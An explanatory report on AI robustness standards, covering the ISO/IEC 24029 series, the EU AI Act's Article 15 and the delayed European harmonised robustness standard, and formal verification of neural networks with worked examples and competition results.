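# Robustness Standards for AI: Which Model Types They Leave Out and What Would Cover Them

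## What a robustness standard specifies, and what "uncovered" means

A robustness standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a published document on how to show that an AI system maintains its performance when its inputs or surroundings change. The change can be accidental, such as fog in front of a self-driving car, or deliberate, such as an attacker altering an image so that the system misreads it. The main international documents come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint subcommittee on AI called SC 42. The most detailed of these documents deal with neural networks, which are made of simple processing elements connected by adjustable weighted links.

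In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) criticize that focus, arguing that other types of AI system remain "largely uncovered". Whether they are right depends on what a robustness test has to specify and how one defines "type" and "uncovered".

### What robustness means

The overview ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) defines robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". This mainly concerns changes in the input data, but the definition is broad enough to include hardware failure. A later standard, ISO/IEC 25059 (ISO/IEC, 2023), keeps the same idea but replaces "performance" with "functional correctness", the degree to which a system gives correct results with the precision needed. The AI sense of "performance" needed another name because software engineers already use the word for speed and efficiency, as arc42,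 a reference site on software quality, explains.

ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, a structured list of qualities that buyers, developers and auditors can use to state what they want from a system. It adapts ISO/IEC 25010, an older list for ordinary software that has reliability as one of its main headings. The online guide *ISO 25010* defines reliability as performing "specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period of time". For AI systems, SC 42 added robustness under that heading, next to qualities such as availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. The draft second edition, ISO/IEC (2025), on which voting closed in March 2026, has the same definition in the same place.

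ISO/IEC 25059 places robustness under reliability, which is slightly odd because reliability concerns specified conditions, while robustness concerns any circumstances. The standard lists some of these circumstances: unseen, biased, adversarial (deliberately misleading) or invalid inputs, external interference, and environmental conditions. Nobody can test a system under every circumstance, so somebody has to decide which ones count before testing starts. The standard's quality model defines terms but contains no tests, and it refers readers to the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks for methods.

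### Five things to fix before testing

For a system to pass or fail a robustness goal, the specification has to fix five things: a domain, a perturbation, a robustness property, a measurement and a threshold. The 2021 overview gives an example of a goal that is too vague: "The trained network has to be robust to inputs dissimilar to its training data." As ISO/IEC point out, the same network can meet this goal fully for unfamiliar inputs from its own field of use and fail it completely for inputs from another field.

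The domain is the set of inputs that the system should handle, described by attributes. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) gives the example of a face-capture system whose domain includes only faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels. The perturbation is the change that the system should withstand. In the standard's medical imaging example, two scans of the same patient are never identical, because the patient lies a little differently, the light in the room changes or later processing adds noise.

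The robustness property defines how the output may respond to the perturbation. Often the property is stability, which means that the output stays the same. However, a model can be stable without being robust. For example, a classifier that labels every patient healthy is stable but useless for diagnosis.

The measurement turns the property into a number, and the right measurement depends on which errors do the most harm. For a filter that selects videos for children, Tamponi and colleagues prefer high precision (nearly everything that gets through is harmless), even if the filter also blocks many acceptable videos. A shop that wants to catch thieves may accept false alarms so that it misses fewer thieves.

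Finally, the threshold separates a pass from a fail. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) requires the tester to set the threshold before the assessment, taking into account the task, the domain, the system's use and existing good practice, and to justify the choice in writing. It gives no numerical thresholds. The timing matters because a developer who could choose the threshold after seeing the results could make any system pass.

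The table gives all five elements for a classifier that looks for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, under each of two perturbations. The numbers are illustrative.

| Element | Slightly rotated image | Different hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Frontal chest X-rays of adults, at least 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, from the hospital that supplied the training images | The same |
| Perturbation | Rotation by up to 5 degrees | X-rays from a hospital in another country, with other machines and other patients |
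| Robustness property | The label stays the same | The classifier tells ill from healthy patients almost as well as before |
| Measurement | Share of X-rays whose label changes | Drop in AUROC |
| Threshold | Less than 2% | Less than 0.05 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen X-ray with tuberculosis a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1. Suppose the tester rotates 1,000 X-rays and 14 labels change. The failure rate is 1.4%, so the classifier passes the rotation test. The same classifier fails the hospital test if its AUROC drops by 0.07, from 0.93 at the original hospital to 0.86 at the foreign one. Calling it "robust" therefore has no definite meaning without saying what it is robust to.

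The two tests also need different data. The rotation test only compares the model's labels before and after rotation, so it doesn't require the true diagnoses, which are needed to compute AUROC.

Tamponi and colleagues describe a real counterpart to the hospital column, a study in which researchers trained a neural network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, then compared its AUROC on further X-rays from Shenzhen with its AUROC on a collection from the United States. The American collection also contains lung abnormalities other than tuberculosis, so a drop in AUROC may reflect different diseases as well as different patients and machines. The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires the main difference between the two datasets to be the one being tested.

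They compare it with a study of kidney cancer, in which a network of the same general family (a convolutional network, common in image analysis) classified images of tissue. The researchers in that study feared manipulation, so they ran six kinds of deliberate attack at three strengths each and counted how often the attacks succeeded. Both systems detect disease in images, but the specification for one would be nearly useless for the other.

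### Who writes the documents, and what force they have

ISO and IEC publish several kinds of document, which differ in whether they contain requirements and how much agreement they represent. A technical report, such as TR 24029-1, gives background and contains no requirements. A technical specification, such as ISO/IEC TS 4213 on measuring the performance of classifiers, can contain requirements, but ISO and IEC use this form when a subject is still developing or there isn't enough agreement for a full standard. An international standard, such as ISO/IEC 24029-2, represents the fullest agreement. Experts draft it in a committee such as SC 42, national standards bodies vote on it, and its requirements use the word "shall". The December 2025 version of Part 3 of the 24029 series is a draft that went out for comment. Following any of these documents is voluntary unless a law, a contract or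 a customer requires it.

A harmonised standard is a European standard with legal effect. The European Commission requests it, one or more of three European organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) write it, and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. If a company then follows the standard, authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). For high-risk AI systems, these can include the robustness requirement of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards for AI.

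European bodies can also adopt an ISO/IEC document as a European one, as they did with TR 24029-1. Adoption does not make it a harmonised standard, although Tamponi and colleagues call it one in passing. A company could not conform to a technical report that contains no requirements.

### Four labels that overlap

Tamponi and colleagues name four types of model: supervised, unsupervised, generative and general-purpose. A supervised model learns from examples that come with the right answer, which the ISO/IEC 22989 vocabulary (ISO/IEC, 2022) calls a label. Training reduces the difference between the model's predictions and the labels (IBM, *What is semi-supervised learning?*). The X-ray classifier is supervised because each training image comes with a diagnosis.

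Unsupervised learning uses only unlabeled data, according to lmodel's *UnsupervisedLearning*, an online entry based on the same vocabulary. An unsupervised model might sort a shop's customers into groups that nobody defined beforehand, which is called clustering.

ISO/IEC's draft amendment to its vocabulary (2025) defines generative systems as those that aim to produce new content, such as text, audio, code, video or images. The AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can competently perform many distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems.

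These labels describe different properties of a model. "Supervised" and "unsupervised" describe how a model learns, and ISO/IEC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2022) accordingly lists both under "machine learning approaches". "Generative" describes what a model produces, and "general-purpose" is a legal category based on its range of uses. "Neural network" describes a model's architecture, and alternatives include decision trees and support vector machines. A model can therefore be both a neural network and supervised.

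A large language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, fits nearly all the categories at once. It is usually a transformer, a type of neural network. It first learns to predict the next piece of a text. The text itself supplies the answer, so nobody has to label it. ISO/IEC call this self-supervised learning, in which supervised learning algorithms are applied to unlabelled data. Developers then usually train the model further on answers that people have written or approved, which is ordinary supervised learning. The model is generative because it writes text, and if it is capable enough at many different tasks, it is also a general-purpose AI model under the Act. If a hospital used the same model only to sort incoming letters into urgent and routine, the model would be a classifier in that role.

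### Scope gaps and method gaps

Tamponi and colleagues write that work on robustness standards deals almost exclusively with neural networks, which it treats as one uniform block, and that this leaves other kinds of system largely uncovered. Their examples of those other kinds are "supervised, unsupervised, generative and general-purpose models". Taken literally, the claim seems odd because it contrasts neural networks with models that are very often neural networks themselves.

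It also conflicts with the documents, which cover supervised neural networks better than any other type of model. ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains robustness proofs using an image classifier that outputs labels such as "car" or "airplane". Most of the metrics in the 2021 overview, such as the true positive rate, require the tester to know the right answer. Many of the examples in the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 come from speech recognition and sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative), and developers normally train such systems on labelled data. Both medical studies that Tamponi and colleagues compare are also about supervised neural networks.

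In fairness, they wrote in November 2025, when they knew Part 3 only as a planned document whose content was uncertain. The rest of their paper suggests two more careful complaints, which call for different remedies.

One meaning of "uncovered" is that a model falls outside what the standards apply to, which is a **scope gap**. All three parts of the ISO/IEC 24029 series concern neural networks, as their common title states, so a decision tree that predicts tuberculosis from blood values lies outside them even though it is supervised. The company that makes it could still run a sound test by varying each blood value within the laboratory's margin of error and counting how often the prediction changes. That test would have all five elements, and ISO/IEC describe their general workflow as one for a neural network "or other technique". But the company could not claim to follow a standard that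 excludes its product.

The other complaint, a **method gap**, is that a standard can include a model in its scope but offer no test that works for it. Imagine a language model that writes a report on each chest X-ray. It is a neural network, and the introduction to ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes the standard's methods as applicable to "all types of neural networks". But if rotating the image slightly changes the report from "lungs clear of tuberculosis" to "no sign of tuberculosis", a test that counts changed outputs will record a failure where a doctor would see none. The tester needs a property to check, such as "the findings stay the same", and a way to measure whether two differently worded reports contain the same findings. If the standard supplies neither, the model is in scope but has no usable test.

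A reader can find a scope gap by reading the scope clause. A method gap shows up only when someone tries to fill in the five elements for a particular model and cannot fill one of them. Closing a scope gap can leave a method gap in its place. For example, common clustering algorithms fall outside the ISO/IEC 24029 series because they are not neural networks. A committee could admit them by changing a few words in the scope clause, but a tester still could not measure a drop in accuracy, because clusters such as customer groups have no correct answer to compare against.

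## The European robustness requirement and its missing harmonised standard

The robustness requirement in Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to every high-risk AI system, whether the system contains a neural network, a decision tree or a clustering algorithm. A system is high-risk because of its use. The examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates people's credit, and safety components for robot-assisted surgery. But Article 15 is written in general terms, and the harmonised standard that should make it testable does not exist yet.

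### What Article 15 requires

Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the Act defines neither "consistent" performance nor "lifecycle". They suggest that low variance over time in a metric such as accuracy could count as consistency. Someone would still have to set a limit on the variance, and a classifier whose accuracy is always low would also count as consistent.

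Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to work with other stakeholders to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. This duty is weak because it sets no deadline for producing a benchmark and does not oblige providers (the companies that put AI systems on the market) to use one.

Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare their system's accuracy and the metrics behind it, but providers choose the metrics themselves. This choice also affects robustness results, because testers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between normal and changed inputs. Nolte and colleagues note that a model can look more robust under one metric than under another. Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 chest X-rays, 50 of them from patients with tuberculosis. On normal images, it correctly identifies 45 of the ill patients and 940 of the 950 healthy ones. On blurred images, it identifies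 only 30 of the ill patients and the same 940 healthy ones. The share of correct answers falls only from 98.5% to 97%, but the share of ill patients it finds falls from 90% to 60%.

Under the robustness requirement in paragraph 4, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which can include redundancy, such as a backup system.

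The same paragraph covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after they go on the market. In a feedback loop, a system's output influences its later input. For example, a lender's model might learn only from customers whose loans it approved, so it would get no data on whether rejected customers would have repaid. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers may also have to address feedback loops in systems that do not keep learning. The output of such a system can still change the data it later receives, which can lower its accuracy and so breach paragraph 1.

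Paragraph 5 requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It lists several kinds of attack, including data poisoning (manipulating the training data) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make the model fail).

A robustness test needs a domain, a perturbation, a robustness property, a measurement and a threshold. Article 15 names broad classes of perturbation, and the system's intended purpose gives a rough idea of the domain, but the provider has to supply the rest. Nolte and colleagues read "as resilient as possible" as the definition of an "appropriate" level of robustness. The phrase sounds like a very high threshold, but they add that providers have to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art and balance robustness against the Act's other requirements, and that the Act accepts some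 residual risk. One provider could test an X-ray classifier on rotations of up to 2 degrees and another on up to 10 degrees, and each could argue that it had done what was possible.

### Accidents and attacks

In machine learning, "robustness" usually covers both accidental changes and deliberate attacks, but the AI Act separates them. Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes, which the Act calls robustness, and paragraph 5 as covering intentional ones, which it calls cybersecurity. Under the Act, an X-ray from a new machine is a robustness problem, while one altered to fool the classifier is a cybersecurity problem. Nolte and colleagues also place jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules, closer to cybersecurity.

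The AI Act's separation of robustness from cybersecurity is fairly new. The 2019 ethics guidelines behind the Act included resilience to attacks under "technical robustness and safety", and the Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its first draft of the law in 2021. Recital 27, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, still uses the old meaning. The EU's Cybersecurity Act also separates the two differently, because its definition of a cyber threat includes accidents. This difference matters because a certificate under that law can count as evidence that an AI system meets the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act.

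The wording also implies different levels of protection. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest this is because providers have more control over faults in their own systems than over what attackers do.

A harmonised standard on robustness in the Act's sense therefore needs to cover only accidental changes. The ISO/IEC 24029 series uses the wider meaning, so a provider who borrowed its tests would have to sort them between two legal requirements. The series also assesses models, specifically neural networks, while Article 15 applies to whole systems, including sensors, databases, user interfaces and software that processes the model's input and output. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers should assess each component and then combine the results. A fragile model might be acceptable if the system detects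 blurred X-rays and sends them to a doctor, while a faulty scanner could cause even a robust model to fail.

### How a standard creates a presumption of conformity

The presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard shifts the burden of proof from the provider to the authorities, as the European Commission explains in its questions and answers on AI standards. An authority that thinks a provider's system isn't robust enough has to prove it.

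The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. Each harmonised standard has an Annex Z that matches its clauses to articles of the law and lists the requirements it leaves out. Before citing a standard, the Commission checks it against the law and against the Commission's request for the standard. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission adds that the European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after citation, and that the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

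European committees can base a harmonised standard on an international one, but only if the international standard fits the Act's definitions and aims. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, did not fit the Act's rules on quality management, so the Commission asked for a new standard. The ISO/IEC 24029 series would probably need changes, because it is limited to neural networks and does not separate accidents from attacks.

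### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023 (M/593), before the Act was final. In June 2025 it replaced this request with an amended version, M/613, to match the final law. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the amended request, lists ten areas, including robustness. Its section on robustness is only two sentences long and calls for specifications that cover everything in Article 15(4).

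The general requirements for all ten areas are more informative, because they require the standards to include, "where applicable", testing procedures, "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods for checking compliance. A clause requiring a classifier to be "suitably robust" would fail this requirement because two inspectors could reach different conclusions about the same system, whereas a clause allowing the label to change for at most 2% of images under a defined rotation would pass.

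According to the request, a standard cannot deal with every intended purpose but has to cover at least "a range of technical solutions and options" from which a manufacturer can choose. The range could include one method for image classifiers, another for clustering and a third for systems that write text, but the request does not require the options to differ by type of model.

Some of the request's wording would also allow a standard with few tests. Specifications can be "process-based", so a standard could require providers to choose their own perturbations, set their own thresholds and record their reasons. The standards also have to reflect the state of the art, which the request defines as accepted good practice, not necessarily including research that is still experimental. Counting changed labels easily fits this definition, but newer ways of judging whether two differently worded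 medical reports contain the same findings may not.

The request requires the standards on accuracy to provide, where justified, metrics and tools specific to certain AI systems. Its section on robustness does not include this requirement.

### The robustness draft

Robustness was originally part of a larger project, the AI trustworthiness framework, or prEN 18229 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). According to StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, the framework was meant to answer five of the Commission's ten requests: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The May 2025 plan, recorded in *AI trustworthiness framework* by DIN, the German standards body, covered accuracy and robustness together in Part 2. Part 1 covered the other three subjects, as shown in *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, an entry by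 ISS, the Serbian standards body.

The committee later divided the framework into smaller parts. *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), published by Luxembourg's standards authority in July 2026, listed separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight, but none for accuracy or robustness. Separate projects for DIN's Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness, began on 4 August 2026.

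| Part of prEN 18229 | Plan in May 2025 | Plan since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Logging |
| 2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency |
| 3 | None | Human oversight |
| 4 | None | Accuracy |
| 5 | None | Robustness |

DIN lists a draft of Part 2, dated January 2027, under the old title "Accuracy and robustness", but its abstract describes a standard on transparency, not robustness.

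DIN's entry for Part 5 gives a start date and the responsible working group, but no scope, current stage, target date or reason for the split. One plausible reason is that work on the other subjects was further along. The draft covering logging, for example, went to public enquiry (the stage at which national bodies and others comment and vote) on 28 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. The split between accuracy and robustness also matches the Commission's request, which lists them as two areas.

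The best published guide to the scope of Part 5 is the description of Part 4, on accuracy, in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It describes Part 4 as containing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. StandICT.eu uses the same wording for the part on transparency, so Part 5 will probably have a similar scope. That wording doesn't limit the scope to neural networks. According to its abstract, the old Part 2 was to contain "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular domains or applications. If Part 5 keeps that approach, it may cover how to choose a test in more detail than how to run one.

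### The Ombudsman's call for transparency

Outsiders have little chance of finding out why the committee split the draft or which test methods it is considering. The European Ombudsman's letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026) notes a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, that the public has no access to the agendas, minutes or membership of JTC 21, the committee responsible for the AI standards. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, but the Commission had told the group that it held no documents showing them.

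The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, closed the case on 25 November 2026. The decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. It accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work, but encouraged the Commission to press them for more transparency and suggested several ways to do so.

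The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards. It has not decided whether that interest extends to committee minutes and participant lists. For robustness, the discussions matter as much as the final text, because a committee that leaves out a test for clustering or generated text may have considered one and rejected it for good reasons.

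### EN 18286 and the new deadlines

EN 18286, on quality management systems for AI providers, is the only harmonised standard in place for the AI Act. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard covers how a company organises its work, so a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements, but its X-ray classifier is not presumed to be robust.

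EN 18286 also gives an idea of how long the last steps take. In their October 2025 statement, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, CEN and CENELEC expected its public enquiry to start within weeks. Citation followed about a year later. In the same statement, they asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts and allowed drafts to skip the final vote after a successful enquiry. They wanted the key standards to be available by the end of 2026, but the robustness standard will almost certainly miss that target.

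The standards had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025. These delays were one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, set the new dates. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The X-ray classifier, as a medical device, would normally fall in the second group.

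If Part 5 takes as long as EN 18286 did, its enquiry must begin around the end of 2026 for the Commission to cite the standard before December 2027. The drafters can presumably reuse work on the old Part 2, but the project began only in August. The Commission's request also expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it.

### What providers can rely on meanwhile

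Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider can comply with Article 15 without one. It then has to show compliance itself by defining the conditions its system will face, testing the system under them and explaining why the results are good enough. It can use the ISO/IEC 24029 series where the methods fit, but doing so gives no presumption of conformity. An authority could accept the tests and still reject the provider's choice of perturbation or threshold.

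According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Omnibus clarifies the scope of the grace period in Article 111(2), which can benefit systems already on the market before the new dates. The Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 15. If a harmonised standard is deficient, the Commission may be able to replace it with its own "common specifications", and the European Ombudsman asked whether it would consider doing so.

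### A scope without methods

Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems and leaves out very few types of model. The Act defines an AI system by its ability to infer outputs from the input it receives. Nolte and colleagues take this to exclude software that only follows rules written by people, but to include models that learn their rules from data. On that reading, a decision tree trained to predict tuberculosis from blood values would be covered if its use is high-risk, as would a clustering algorithm or a language model in a high-risk system. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have separate duties under Article 55, and a voluntary Code of Practice helps developers comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. But a high-risk system built on a general-purpose model still has to meet Article 15.

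A standard that covers Article 15(4) in full, as the Commission requested, would be equally broad. The scope of Part 5 should therefore resolve the complaint by Tamponi and colleagues that standards leave most types of model uncovered, but the standard could still lack methods for many of them. General instructions might be enough for the provider of the decision tree, who can count changed predictions, but they would not specify what the provider of a clustering system should measure.

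## Proving that a neural network is robust: ISO/IEC 24029-2

Testing a classifier on 1,000 rotated chest X-rays shows how it handles those images at the angles tested. Some other angle, or a little noise, might still change a label. ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to rule this out with formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving a statement about every input in a set. Such sets are far too large to test every input individually. If noise can make each pixel of a 1,024 by 1,024 greyscale image one level brighter or darker, the image has up to 3^1,048,576 versions.

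### The three steps

The tester first describes the network as a mathematical function. The X-ray classifier, for example, takes the brightness of each pixel, computes a probability for each label and returns the most probable label. The tester then writes the requirement as a statement that is either true or false. A formal method checks the statement and returns a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the requirement) or no answer. If it returns no answer, the network may still be robust.

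The most common requirement is local stability around a test input x:

for every x′ within distance ε of x, f(x′) = f(x).

Here f(x) is the label the network gives to x, and ε is the size of the perturbation. Testers often define the distance as the largest change to any single input value, so with ε = 0.1, every value can rise or fall by up to 0.1.

### Local and global robustness

The formula above describes local robustness, which covers one input and variations of it. ISO/IEC give the example of a photo of a car that the network must still label "car" after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. A local proof does not extend to other inputs, so even if a tester proves stability for 1,000 X-rays, the next patient's X-ray has no proof. The tester still has to judge the network's robustness for new patients from a sample.

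A global property holds for all possible inputs, but applying the formula to every x does not give a useful one. A tester could turn an X-ray of a healthy patient into one of an ill patient through a series of changes, each smaller than ε. If none of these changes may alter the label, both X-rays must get the same label. The same holds for any two images, so only a classifier that gives every image the same label would pass.

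Global properties therefore usually take another form, such as a safety rule for a range of inputs. According to ISO/IEC, this works best when each input has its own meaning, as in a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. An engineer can specify the valid distances and speeds for such a system, but not the combinations of pixels that make a valid chest X-ray.

### Stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability

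The standard defines four properties and expects that others may follow. **Stability**, the property in the formula above, means that the output stays the same throughout a region. The tester can check whether the network is stable in a given region or look for the largest region in which it is stable. The standard recommends stability for classification and other decision-making. The tester needs some prior knowledge of the expected output, to know that the right answer is the same throughout the region.

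**Sensitivity** is how much the output varies when the inputs change, and it suits networks that predict a number. For example, if a network estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part, its estimate might be allowed to change by at most 50 flight hours when a sensor reading is off by 5%.

The standard's note on sensitivity seems to contain a mistake. It describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output when an input change is informative, which contradicts the definition. The earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), correctly describes a sensitive network as responding to informative changes and a stable one as ignoring noise, both of which a good X-ray classifier has to do.

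**Relevance** ranks the inputs by their influence on the output. For a network that recognises vehicles, the tester might check that the most influential pixels lie on the wheels. This can reveal a classifier that gets the right answer for the wrong reason, such as one that relies on a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray. Experts can disagree about which ranking is acceptable, and ISO/IEC suggest settling the disagreement by vote.

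**Reachability** concerns whether a network that acts repeatedly in an environment can ever bring about a certain state, such as a collision between two aircraft. This makes it the natural property to check for agents. The tester also needs a model of the environment, and the proof is only as reliable as that model.

### Solvers and abstract interpretation

A small example shows how the two main kinds of method work. Take a network with two inputs, x = (0.6, 0.2), and the score

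ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2) − 0.5.

A positive score means class A. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The score for x is 0.4 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.7, so the network assigns x to class A. To prove local stability, the tester must show that the score stays positive for every input within ε of x.

Abstract interpretation calculates a range guaranteed to contain every possible output. Its simplest version, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value at each step.

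| Quantity | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| x2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.8 |
| ReLU(x1 + x2) | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Score, by interval bounds | 0.3 to 1.1 | −0.1 to 1.5 |
| Score, true range | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 1.1 |
| Result of interval bounds | Proof | No answer |

With ε = 0.2, the interval lower bound on the score is −0.1, although the true minimum is 0.3. A score of −0.1 would require x2 to be 0.4 in the first term and 0 in the second. Interval bounds include this impossible case because they treat the two terms separately.

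One remedy is to split the region. The interval bounds give a minimum score of 0.1 when x2 lies between 0 and 0.2, and also when it lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Both minimums are positive, which proves that the score is positive across the whole region. Another remedy is to use linear formulas as bounds instead of fixed numbers. ReLU(z) is never less than z, so the score is never less than (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2) − 0.5. The x2 terms cancel, leaving 2·x1 − 0.5, and the minimum is exactly 0.3.

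A solver looks for an exact answer by checking whether any input in the region gives a score of zero or less. Each ReLU either passes its input through or returns zero, so two ReLUs have four combinations, and in each the score is a simple linear formula. For ε = 0.2, the solver finds a minimum score of 0.3 and returns a proof. For ε = 0.4, it can return the counterexample (0.2, 0.2), whose score is −0.1. The network is stable for every ε below 0.35.

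Solvers can be slow because each ReLU doubles the number of combinations, so a network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Solvers can rule out many of these early, but *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) explains that computing exact bounds often takes exponential time. Abstract interpretation is much faster but gives more false alarms, where the calculated range breaks the requirement but the network does not.

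### Which networks and data the standard covers

Clause 6 of the standard discusses four architectures and notes that the list is incomplete:

- *Piecewise linear networks* use ReLU and similar functions, so both kinds of method above apply to them. ISO/IEC wrote in 2023 that most current neural networks belonged to this group, but large language models do not.
- *Binarized networks* work mainly with two values to save memory and computing power. A tester can translate one exactly into a logical formula and give it to a solver.
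- *Recurrent networks* process a sequence step by step and keep an internal state. One method trains a simpler "shadow model" to imitate the network and then checks the shadow model. The result carries over to the network only if the imitation is close enough. Abstract interpretation can also prove local robustness for some recurrent networks directly.
- *Transformers* use self-attention, which weighs the parts of an input against each other. ISO/IEC call the self-attention layers the hardest part to verify and describe a method that breaks them into smaller operations.

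The standard also covers several types of data. Images, sound and robot sensors have numerical attributes, such as brightness or amplitude, so ε has a clear meaning. Text, graphs and program code can have non-numerical attributes. For example, no word lies halfway between "clear" and "cloudy", so verifiers for text usually change a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. But a small region around an embedding may leave out real synonyms and contain many points that match no word.

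ISO/IEC acknowledge that formal methods can be hard to scale, but say the methods are "still applicable to all types of neural networks". The best evidence on this comes from an annual competition.

### What verifiers can solve in 2026

VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has compared verification tools since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a valid counterexample in time. The organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It combines linear bounds with splitting, as in the two remedies above. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook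 University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

Almost a third of the problems involve classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters (adjustable weights), so the 94% is less impressive than it looks. The table shows the winner's results on eight of the 24 sets of problems.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
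| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same label for a region around paraphrases | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice follows a safety rule | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Estimate stays in range or moves in the right direction | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label under pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
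| Binarized traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label under pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label under pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | Image shows a car at the requested distance | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Same label under pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A problem counts as solved even when the tool disproves the property. For the sentence classifiers, 61% of the properties turned out to be false. These classifiers take embeddings from a much larger language model as input, and the tools do not verify that model.

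Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has roughly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner solved all 18 of its problems, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. The image generators have only five inputs, which keeps the region to be checked small. The property being verified also depends on a second network that uses the image to estimate the car's distance, so the image could still be wrong even if the proof succeeds.

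The perturbations are often tiny. In one set of problems, on object recognition by indoor robots, the winner solved 99 of 100, but the camera turns by angles such as 0.00025 degrees. The image rotation in the standard's example is 5 degrees, 20,000 times as large.

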